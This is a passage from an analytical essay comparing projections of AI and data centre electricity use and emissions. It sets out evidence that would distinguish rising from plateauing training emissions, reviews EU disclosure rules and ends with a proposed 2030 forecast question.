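Nobody publishes a regular forecast of emissions from training alone. The official projections cover all data centres, which also run websites, video streaming and company databases. Some academic projections cover all AI computing, both training and inference. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) collects estimates that AI accounted for only 5–15% of data centres' electricity in 2023. Whether the totals rise or level off therefore can't confirm or refute Patterson's prediction about training. But the projections require numbers for the assumptions the two camps dispute, such as how fast computing will grow and how clean its electricity will be.

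### Counting servers instead of extrapolating a benchmark

Thompson's team started from a benchmark score and worked out how much computing a better score would take. Energy forecasters usually start from the equipment. They estimate how many servers are in use from manufacturers' shipments and the number of years owners keep the machines, and then multiply:

electricity = servers in use × full power per server × utilisation × hours × PUE

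*Utilisation* here means the average share of full power that the servers draw. A hypothetical fleet of a million AI servers, each drawing 10 kilowatts at full power, would use about 63 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2. On grids that emit 350 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity would emit 22 million tonnes of CO2.

This method applies the calculation for a single training run to every server in the world. Kamiya and Coroamă call it a *bottom-up* model. Factory output limits the number of chips it can include, and other researchers can check each term separately. It is weaker for later years. Nobody has ordered the servers of 2035 yet, so the modeller has to assume a growth rate for shipments, which makes the forecast partly an extrapolation again.

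Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed more than 100 publications on data centres' energy use. Some used bottom-up models, some added up measurements from companies or countries, and others scaled up one year's estimate using an indicator such as internet traffic. They graded each study's quality independently and settled their differences by discussion. They had planned to use fixed criteria, but the studies varied too much, so the grades are matters of judgement.

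The results nevertheless differ by grade. For 2023, the global studies with the lowest grade, all of them extrapolations, range from 480 to 2,000 TWh. Those graded "high" range from 210 to 440 TWh and average 335 TWh. To check this, Kamiya and Coroamă added up regional studies, which gave a central estimate of 360 TWh, and data from 60 large operators, which gave 300–380 TWh, the range they adopted as their estimate. Whether the main author worked for a university, a company or a government did not predict a study's quality.

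Projections for 2030 differ far more, from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead. Some purposes still require longer projections. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, which Kamiya later co-wrote with Fan, Wilson and colleagues, projects 1,800 to 5,000 TWh for 2050.

### The International Energy Agency's changing outlook

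The IEA's forecasts are the most widely used, and the agency revised them twice between April 2025 and November 2026. Its first full study, *Energy and AI* (April 2025), put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year, rising to 300 million by 2035 in the main case. Three other cases assumed faster AI adoption, greater efficiency gains, or slow adoption and supply bottlenecks. Projected electricity use for 2035 ranged from about 700 TWh in the slow case to more than 1,700 TWh in the fast one.

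In April 2026 the IEA raised its projection for 2035 emissions to about 350 million tonnes, twice the present level. It expected electricity use to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. This was close to its earlier projection because shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections were delaying construction, which roughly offset a boom in investment. The largest technology companies' capital spending was set to rise by 75% in 2026. After 2030, the agency saw more room for growth as suppliers caught up and people used AI for more energy-intensive tasks.

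Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the November edition, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, projects that data centre emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 and electricity use will double to about 1,000 TWh. If the starting point is still about 175 million tonnes, emissions would reach roughly 300 million tonnes in 2030, the level the first study had expected for 2035.

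Electricity use doubles in this projection while emissions rise by only 70%, so carbon intensity falls by 15%, or about 3% a year. Google's local grids improved at about the same pace between 2023 and 2025. The agency expects the power supply to differ greatly by region:

| Region | Main source of data centres' electricity in 2030 | Rough emissions from the fossil fuel named or left over |
|---|---|---|
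| United States | about 60% natural gas | 240 g per kWh |
| China (AI data centres) | nearly half coal | up to 450 g per kWh |
| European Union | about 70% renewables | at most 120 g per kWh, if gas supplies the rest |

The last column assumes 400 grams per kilowatt-hour for gas and 900 for coal. Patterson's team predicted a plateau if developers move to places with clean electricity. The IEA expects the opposite in the United States, where gas alone would keep data centres' carbon intensity well above that of the clean sites in Patterson's examples.

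The IEA's main projection assumes that growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres will slow sharply. Their use rose 50% in 2025, but the IEA expected it only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. If these sites used 100 TWh in 2025, tripling would bring them to 300 TWh in 2030. Growth of 50% a year would bring them to about 760 TWh and raise the total for all data centres from the projected 950 TWh to about 1,400 TWh. The shortages make a slowdown plausible for a few years, but the electricity needed to run newly sold AI chips has recently been growing about 1.8-fold a year, so there is a real risk that the projection is too low.

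The projections could also be too high. The IEA notes that companies can no longer pay for all this construction from their own funds, so growth depends on investors' confidence in AI. In the agency's slow case from 2025, data centres use 700 TWh in 2035, 44% more than in 2025. If carbon intensity kept falling by 3% a year, emissions would be only about 6% higher. A near-plateau in total emissions is therefore within the range the agency has considered, but weak demand and scarce equipment would contribute more to it than the practices that Patterson's team recommends.

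Fuel prices add another uncertainty. In its November outlook, the IEA stresses the "profound uncertainty" caused by the Hormuz crisis (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*). The IEA had warned in April that the conflict in the Middle East could affect which fuels companies choose for data centres and where they build them.

### Counting AI alone and adding manufacture

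Studies limited to AI give smaller totals that grow faster. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025) estimates AI's emissions in 2025 at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes. The range is wide because companies don't disclose enough data to separate AI's emissions from those of their other computing.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects emissions from the locations of AI data centres, the carbon intensity of their local grids and any on-site generators. Emissions rise from 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 to 68.7 million in 2030, or about 22% a year. If grids follow a path to net zero, the 2030 figure is 48.3 million, which is 30% lower but still more than double the 2024 level. On-site fossil-fuel plants would reduce that saving.

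Including manufacturing raises the totals and makes the starting level less certain. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to an economic model of climate change, lists estimates of data centres' emissions around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes. The estimates differ in scope and in whether they include manufacturing. The paper starts the AI sector at 220 million tonnes, several times the estimates for AI alone in 2025, because it uses all data centres as a stand-in for AI. This starting level is therefore probably much too high.

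*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, from the research arm of the insurer Allianz, puts AI's emissions at 329 million tonnes if power supplies become cleaner quickly. This is probably a total over several years, and so not comparable with the IEA's 350 million for all data centres. Allianz equates the 329 million tonnes with $79 billion of climate damage, or $240 a tonne. At that rate, the $13 billion of damage it attributes to AI each year works out at about 54 million tonnes, and the $50 billion it considers possible by 2030 at a little over 200 million.

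On Allianz's fast path, purchased electricity's share of AI's footprint falls from more than 70% to about half by 2030, while manufacturing's share rises to nearly half. The forecast therefore depends increasingly on how chip factories get their power, which the IEA's figures for data centre electricity don't cover.

### The present level in the United States

A projection can also be wrong because it starts from a wrong estimate of current emissions. Borenstein and McDermott reported a Harvard study that put the emissions of 403 large American data centres at 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers a similar group, the very large sites that cloud companies run. Its central estimate is about 45 million tonnes a year, 75% more.

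The two studies barely differ on electricity. The hyperscale study's 45 million tonnes, at 545 grams of carbon per kilowatt-hour, imply about 83 TWh, compared with 82 in the Harvard study. The Harvard study's average carbon intensity is only 313 grams, which accounts for nearly the whole gap in emissions. The hyperscale study suggests that its intensity is high because its sites cluster on grids that are dirtier than average. That may be partly true, but it's hard to see why the sites in the Harvard study, which are also among the country's largest, would have a much cleaner supply. These two careful estimates of current emissions differ by more than the IEA expects emissions to grow in five years.

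Utilisation is also uncertain. The hyperscale study's central scenario sets it at 0.58, and raising it to 0.70 would increase emissions by about a fifth if electricity use rises in proportion.

The 403 sites make up less than half of the American total. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* cites a government-funded estimate that the country's data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. At the Harvard study's average carbon intensity, that would have caused about 55 million tonnes of emissions.

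The global level of emissions is less disputed. The Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* puts 2025 emissions at no less than 170 million tonnes, based on the grids that physically supply the sites. That figure is very close to the IEA's starting point.

A British forecast shows how much projected emissions depend on the assumed carbon intensity of electricity. The government published projected emissions for 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2035, and Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* calculated that they implied less than 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The government's target for the grid in 2030 is 50 grams. Running at full capacity all year, the data centres would emit less than 0.2 million tonnes at the implied intensity, 4.9 million at the grid target, and about 39 million if they burned gas at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

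### The Sierra Club's count of planned gas plants

The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, gives the highest American forecast. Its report *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* warns that the country's whole power sector could emit 2.3 billion tons of CO2 in 2030, about as much as in 2011, because nearly 250 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres are planned or under construction.

*New Data Centers in the US Set to Wipe Out 15 Years* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a 42% increase in all American emissions. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Sierra Club report says AI data centers could undo 15 years* (2026) puts the increase at 680 million tons. These figures are consistent only if the 42% applies to the power sector, since a 42% rise to 2.3 billion tons means a starting level of 1.62 billion and an increase of 680 million. If these are short tons, the increase is about 617 million metric tons.

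That increase is about five times the growth in emissions the IEA expects from all the world's data centres by 2030, and eleven times the rough figure of 55 million tonnes for American data centres in 2023. Gas plants emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour would have to generate about 1,500 TWh to produce it, with all 250 gigawatts running about 70% of the time. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use about 1,000 TWh. Part of the increase could come from coal plants that utilities keep open longer, a practice the Sierra Club also criticises, but closing a gap this large would take a great deal of coal.

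The main difference is that the Sierra Club's total depends on plans becoming working power stations within four years. There are good reasons to doubt that they will:

- Manufacturers' order books for gas turbines are full as far ahead as 2032, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*.
- IEA satellite tracking shows that developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the American projects with on-site gas. The agency expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030. The Sierra Club's 250 gigawatts also include plants elsewhere on the grid, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.
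- On-site plants need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings. Even at full demand, they would therefore run at only 59–77% of capacity on average.

The Sierra Club itself had warned earlier, in a report written with the shareholder group As You Sow, that exaggerated forecasts of data centres' power needs were driving a rush to build gas plants (As You Sow, *New Report Finds Data Center Demand Overstated*, 2025). Both warnings can be right, since utilities may build plants for demand that never arrives. But those plants would run less and emit less, so the earlier warning is a reason to treat the later total as an upper limit.

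The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), another campaign group, found 74 gas plants planned for data centres that would emit nearly 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. This is close to the Sierra Club's increase but doesn't independently support the date, because both estimates assume that developers build what they have planned. Fortune (2026) put the likely rise in power-sector emissions at 20%, less than half the Sierra Club's figure.

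A small number of the planned projects could still make the IEA's projection wrong if they are built. Fortune describes two plants in West Texas, one for Amazon and the Chevron plant for Microsoft, which could together generate more than 10 gigawatts. Running at 10 gigawatts all year, they would produce about 88 TWh, more than the 403 sites in the Harvard study used. The Sierra Club calculates that the twelve largest data centres with on-site gas could emit nearly 180 million tons a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres emit now. A decision to stop these projects could also make the projection wrong. Texas's governor recently announced a pause in approvals for data centres.

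### Why the results differ

The table gives figures in tonnes, with the Sierra Club's converted from short tons. Allianz's starting level and result are the rough values worked out from its damage estimates.

| Projection | What it covers | Starting level | Growth and power supply | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | All data centres | 180 million t | Main case of four | 300 million t in 2035 | How widely people adopt AI |
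| IEA, April 2026 | All data centres | about 175 million t in 2025 | Electricity use doubles by 2030 | 350 million t in 2035 | Growth after shortages ease |
| IEA, November 2026 | All data centres | not given by Kitson | Electricity use doubles by 2030; mostly gas in the US | 70% higher in 2030 | Slow improvement of the power supply |
| *AI climate trajectories* | AI data centres | 20.4 million t in 2024 | Local grids and on-site plants | 68.7 million t in 2030, or 48.3 million on a net-zero path | Growth of AI sites |
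| Allianz | AI, including manufacture | about 54 million t | Damage almost quadruples | over 200 million t in 2030 | Inclusion of manufacture |
| Sierra Club | Whole US power sector | 1.47 billion t | 250 GW of new gas plants | 2.09 billion t in 2030 | Developers build every planned plant in time |

The projections disagree about how much emissions will grow, but none of their central figures shows a fall by 2030. Patterson's team predicted that total emissions from training would fall by then, which would require a very different trend from that in the rest of AI. That could happen if inference accounted for most of the growth.

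### The record of earlier forecasts

Alarming forecasts of computers' electricity use have a poor record. Kamiya and Coroamă recall the slogan "Dig more coal, PCs are coming" from around 2000, and a warning in the late 2010s that a "tsunami of data" could consume a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025. The IEA projects that data centres, which are one part of what that warning covered, will use only about 3% in 2030. A 2015 extrapolation put data centres' electricity use in 2020 at up to 1,200 TWh, about six times the better estimates made later.

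The best-known correction is a bottom-up estimate that Eric Masanet, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published in Science in February 2020, which is the source of the precedent that Patterson's team cited. Data centres' electricity use rose 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, according to Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The 550% growth in computing, which Axios' *Study: Data centers use less energy than expected* (2020) also reported, refers to the number of compute instances.

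A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer and shares a physical server with others. Electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year, almost exactly offsetting the growth in the number of instances. But that number is only a rough measure of computing because it doesn't account for how many operations the instances perform.

Electricity use may also have been less stable than the 6% suggests. Mytton describes a review he co-wrote of 258 estimates, which found only two research groups with credible global models. One was Masanet's, and the other, at Germany's Borderstep Institute, put electricity use in 2021 at 350–500 TWh. If both groups were right, use had risen by at least 70% in three years. The IEA's later estimate for 2022 is only 240–340 TWh, so at least part of the gap between the two groups' figures probably comes from their models.

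Data centres' electricity use in the United States undoubtedly rose, from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023. Worldwide, Kamiya and Coroamă's estimate for 2023 is 46–85% higher than Masanet's for 2018. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* dates the start of the faster growth to 2017 and attributes it to cloud computing, online video and social media as well as AI.

AI can't have caused most of the early increase. Data centres' global electricity use rose by between 95 and 175 TWh from 2018 to 2023, and AI used only 10 to 50 TWh at the end of that period. The largest companies' general expansion mattered more. Electricity use at the four biggest operators more than tripled in those five years, from about 35 TWh to over 110 TWh, of which data centres used around 80%. Companies that had already moved work from half-empty server rooms to efficient cloud sites couldn't save that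 energy again. AI then added demand that grew too fast for efficiency gains to offset.

If the slow growth of 2010–2018 had continued, data centres would have used about 215 TWh of electricity in 2025, less than half of the actual 485 TWh. Projecting that trend forward would therefore have been as wrong as the alarmist forecasts made before 2020. The IEA did better with its first forecast, which matched the 17% growth in 2025. But that is only one year, and companies had already ordered most of the equipment for it.

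## Evidence that would tell a rise from a plateau

Five measurements would come closer to settling the dispute about training than forecasts for entire data centres do.

| Measurement | If emissions keep rising | If they level off and then fall | Data needed | Who publishes the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's total training energy per year | Grows in most years | Stops growing, then falls | Metered electricity for all training, including trial runs | Nobody regularly; Google measured one week a year in 2019–2021 |
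| Growth of computing against hardware efficiency | Computing grows faster | Efficiency keeps up | All training computing, and the chips used | Epoch AI, as estimates, mainly for the largest runs |
| Location-based emissions of training sites | Grow | Level off, even if electricity use grows | Electricity use per site, including on-site generators | Companies give totals for a region or the whole company |
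| Energy for a fixed result against energy for the newest model | The newest model takes more energy each year | The newest model's energy stops rising | Energy for old and new results | A few developers, mostly of open models |
| Emissions including manufacture | Total grows | Total falls too | Chips bought, their footprint and their years of use | Google for its TPUs, Nvidia in part |

Total training energy is the most direct test. It has to include the energy used to run failed trials, generate synthetic training data and generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Otherwise a developer could report a plateau just because computation had moved from the final run to the stages around it. A single flat year would prove little, since large data centres open at irregular intervals.

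For the second test, if chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and the carbon intensity of grids falls by 3% a year, emissions will rise if total training computing grows by more than 44% a year (1.40 ÷ 0.97). Computing for the largest language models is growing about fivefold a year, but nobody knows the rate for all training.

A plateau in the electricity use of AI as a whole should show up in chip sales years earlier. The power needed to run each year's new AI chips has recently grown about 1.8-fold a year. If sales now levelled off and owners kept each chip for five years, the power needed by all chips in service would still rise 2.3-fold over the next four years, because the chips being retired would come from years with much smaller sales. Growth would stop at once only if sales fell by about 90%. Training alone could level off sooner if developers moved chips to inference.

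The third test gives no credit for clean power contracted on the same grid and matched by the hour. Patterson's team counted that power in its own figures and could fairly object. Sites should therefore report both location-based emissions and emissions calculated with hourly matching. If the first figure rises while the second falls, whether emissions are rising depends on whether the contracts got new plants built.

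The fourth test compares the newest model's energy use with the energy needed to repeat last year's best result. Both sides expect the energy for a fixed result to fall. At recent rates of progress in methods and chips, the repeat takes about 24% of the original energy, so the newest model can use up to 4.2 times as much as the repeat without exceeding its predecessor. If its energy use is triple its predecessor's, as has happened with the largest models, the multiple is about 12.6. Publishing this multiple would show how much of the saving developers use for better models. Researchers would have to choose the performance level in advance, because the measured savings depend heavily on it.

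The fifth test shows whether a plateau in operational emissions would lower the total, but it can't refute Patterson's prediction, which left out manufacture. For the models in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, manufacture made up between 12% and 58% of training emissions, with a median of 23%. At that median, a 67% rise in manufacturing emissions would cancel a 20% fall in operational ones.

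### Figures that fit either outcome

Companies and journalists often cite four figures that can't show whether emissions will rise or level off: PUE, energy per query, machine learning's share of a company's electricity, and market-based emissions. Two hypothetical companies each use 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Both have a PUE of 1.10, use 15% of their electricity for machine learning, and match all their electricity with renewable certificates. Over five years, both cut their energy per query tenfold.

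The first company still uses 10 terawatt-hours at the end, and the second uses 50. If two-fifths of machine learning's electricity goes to training, training uses 0.6 terawatt-hours at the first company and 3 at the second. Yet all four figures are the same for both companies.

Gujral and colleagues point out that large data centres already have a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2, but their total energy use keeps growing because the computing equipment uses more. Machine learning's share of a company's electricity use becomes useful once the company also publishes its total use and the split between training and inference.

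### Whether efficiency or a shortage stopped the growth

If the electricity used for training did level off, the cause would still be unclear. Suppose developers can't get any more grid connections and replace old chips with better ones, so their computing grows exactly as fast as hardware efficiency improves. The second test would then give the same result as if efficiency had caught up with demand. The two cases differ in how developers would respond to an offer of more power.

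| Cause of the plateau | Signs while electricity use is flat | What happens when the limit eases |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency has caught up with demand | Chips, power and money are available, but developers don't use more | Little change |
| Power shortage | Chips wait for electricity, and sites with a connection sell at a premium | Use jumps as connections open |
| Chip shortage | Finished sites wait for chips, and rental prices for chips rise | Use jumps as deliveries recover |
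| Lack of money | Developers cancel orders, and rental prices for chips fall | Use rises when investors return |

The IEA expects the shortages that now delay data centre construction to ease after 2030. If electricity use then jumps, those shortages were the main cause of any earlier plateau. Researchers would have to wait a year or two after the shortages ease to find out, because new sites take time to build, and they would need separate electricity figures for training.

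Which side was right also depends on why emissions level off. Thompson's team expected costs to slow progress, so a plateau caused by developers running out of money would fit its argument at least as well as Patterson's.

### How to detect a rebound effect

Measuring a rebound effect requires a change in the cost of computing that is unrelated to how profitable investors expect AI to be. Candidates include a factory fire that makes one type of chip scarce, a new tax on electricity in one region, or a cloud provider's price cut for only some customers. If the provider cut the price because demand was weak, the comparison would understate the response. DeepSeek's efficient models don't qualify because they changed both the cost of computing and investors' expectations.

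Researchers would then compare developers who faced the new price with similar ones who didn't. In an invented example, the price of computing falls by 20% for one group and stays the same for the other. A year later, the first group has increased its computing by 30% and the second by 10%. The price cut therefore accounts for about 18% more computing (1.30 ÷ 1.10), which gives an elasticity of about 0.75 when calculated with logarithms.

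In a typical year, new chips provide 49% more computing per dollar and 40% more per joule. If people used no more computing, electricity use would fall by 29%. With an elasticity of 0.75, it would fall by only 4%, because the rebound would cancel most of the saving.

The count has to cover all of a developer's computing. If it covers only the cheaper chips, work moved from other chips looks like growth. A short price change also won't reveal slower responses, such as a decision to build a new data centre. No published study of AI training has used this method, and developers would have to share their computing records for anyone to try it.

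### What developers have to disclose

The European Union has the most relevant rules, but they don't produce the figure that the first test needs. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document their energy consumption. According to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), the requirement covers known or estimated energy use in training and operation. Providers must give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

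The strictness of the duty is also disputed. A Code of Practice helps providers comply with the Act. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the Code's exemption for missing energy data made the duty unenforceable. The European Commission had replied that it could judge only the Code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

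The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints against EU institutions but can't force them to act. She closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's aims (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Amendments in July 2026 left the Act's main duties for general-purpose models generally unchanged, according to a guide from the law firm CMS (2026). The Commission is also studying a possible energy label for AI.

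Separate EU rules require operators of larger data centres to report their energy and water use. The European Commission publishes only aggregated figures, because Article 5 of the 2024 rules makes the data for each site confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had both proposed this article, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission told them that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources close to the Commission said it feared that operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's data.

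Even with confidentiality, reporting has been poor. Only about 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable, which leaves reliable data for roughly 29% of eligible sites. In September the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports challenged the secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, as Stanciuc reported in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026).

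The European Commission proposed a public label for individual data centres on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinise it. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reported that the July draft graded sites from A to G on only two measures, PUE and water use. A PUE of 1.15 or less earned an A, so a site that stayed at 1.10 could double its electricity use and keep its grade. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) had criticised an earlier draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment.

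The label could help more with the third test. Under the July draft, it would also show how much time-matched power from new plants a site uses. That would be better evidence than yearly certificates, which the draft's basic indicator accepts. The first labels are due in August 2027, and a review by the end of 2028 could add some auditing and indicators for computing equipment. The European Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

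The AI Act covers models and the data-centre rules cover buildings, so even complete reporting under both would not give a developer's yearly total for training. In the United States, a 2024 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would have created a voluntary reporting system, but Congress did not pass it.

Voluntary disclosure is patchy. Morand's team examined 897 notable models and found that developers gave the length of training for 22%, the number of chips for 19% and both for only 15%. The team proposes a standard table for reporting these figures along with the type of chip and server, how busy the hardware was, the PUE and the location. This would make estimates for single models much more reliable. But the table covers only the final training run, so developers would also have to report their trial runs before anyone could calculate a yearly total.

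### A forecast question for 2030

Since nobody publishes total training emissions, a question that someone can actually resolve in 2031 has to use a substitute. The largest final runs are the best available:

*Will training the ten largest AI models released in 2030 have emitted at least 10% less in total than training the ten largest released in 2028?*

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Scope | Location-based emissions from the electricity for final training runs, including cooling; no trial runs, inference or manufacture |
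| Largest | Most training computing, according to Epoch AI's database of notable models on 1 July 2031 |
| Calculation | Computing ÷ hardware efficiency × PUE × carbon intensity |
| Carbon intensity | The regional grid's average if the site is public, otherwise the country's; on-site gas plants at their own rate |
| Missing details | The most common chip on that year's list, 27% of its peak speed and a PUE of 1.2 |
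| Missing developers | If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has no estimate for a year, add one run equal to that year's largest |
| Threshold | Yes if the 2030 total is no more than 90% of the 2028 total; otherwise no |
| No result | Epoch AI stops updating the database before July 2031 |

The 10% margin keeps a small estimation error from deciding the result. If chips improve by 40% a year and grids by 3%, a "yes" requires computing for these models to grow by no more than about 37% a year between 2028 and 2030, far below today's fivefold growth.

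A "yes" would support the plateau prediction without proving it, since emissions from trial runs or smaller models could still be rising. A "no" would be harder to interpret, because Patterson's team predicted a plateau only if the whole field adopted its practices. Knowing which chips, data centres and grids developers used for the 2030 models would help. If they had used efficient chips and clean grids and emissions had still risen, the prediction would have failed for these models. If they had relied on gas plants, the result would show only that they hadn't met the prediction's condition.
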